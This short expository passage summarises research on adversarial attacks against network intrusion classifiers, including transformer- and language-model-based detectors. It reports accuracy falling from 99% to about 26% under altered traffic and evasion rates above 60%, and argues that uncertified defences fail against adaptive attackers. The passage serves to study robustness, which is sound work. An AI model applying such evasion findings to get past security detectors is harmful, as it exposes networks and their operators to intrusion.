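Uncertified networks can lose much of their accuracy, as recent evaluations show. *Adversarial Pre-Padding* (2025) tested altered traffic on classifiers that use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and their accuracy fell from 99% to as low as 25.68%. Li cites tests on several modern datasets in which changes to features that a sender directly controls got past intrusion detectors based on language models more than 60% of the time.

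Defences without certificates have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until someone designs a stronger attack or merely tunes an existing one better. A network's accuracy against the worst alterations is therefore at most its measured accuracy under attack, and it is at least its certified accuracy.
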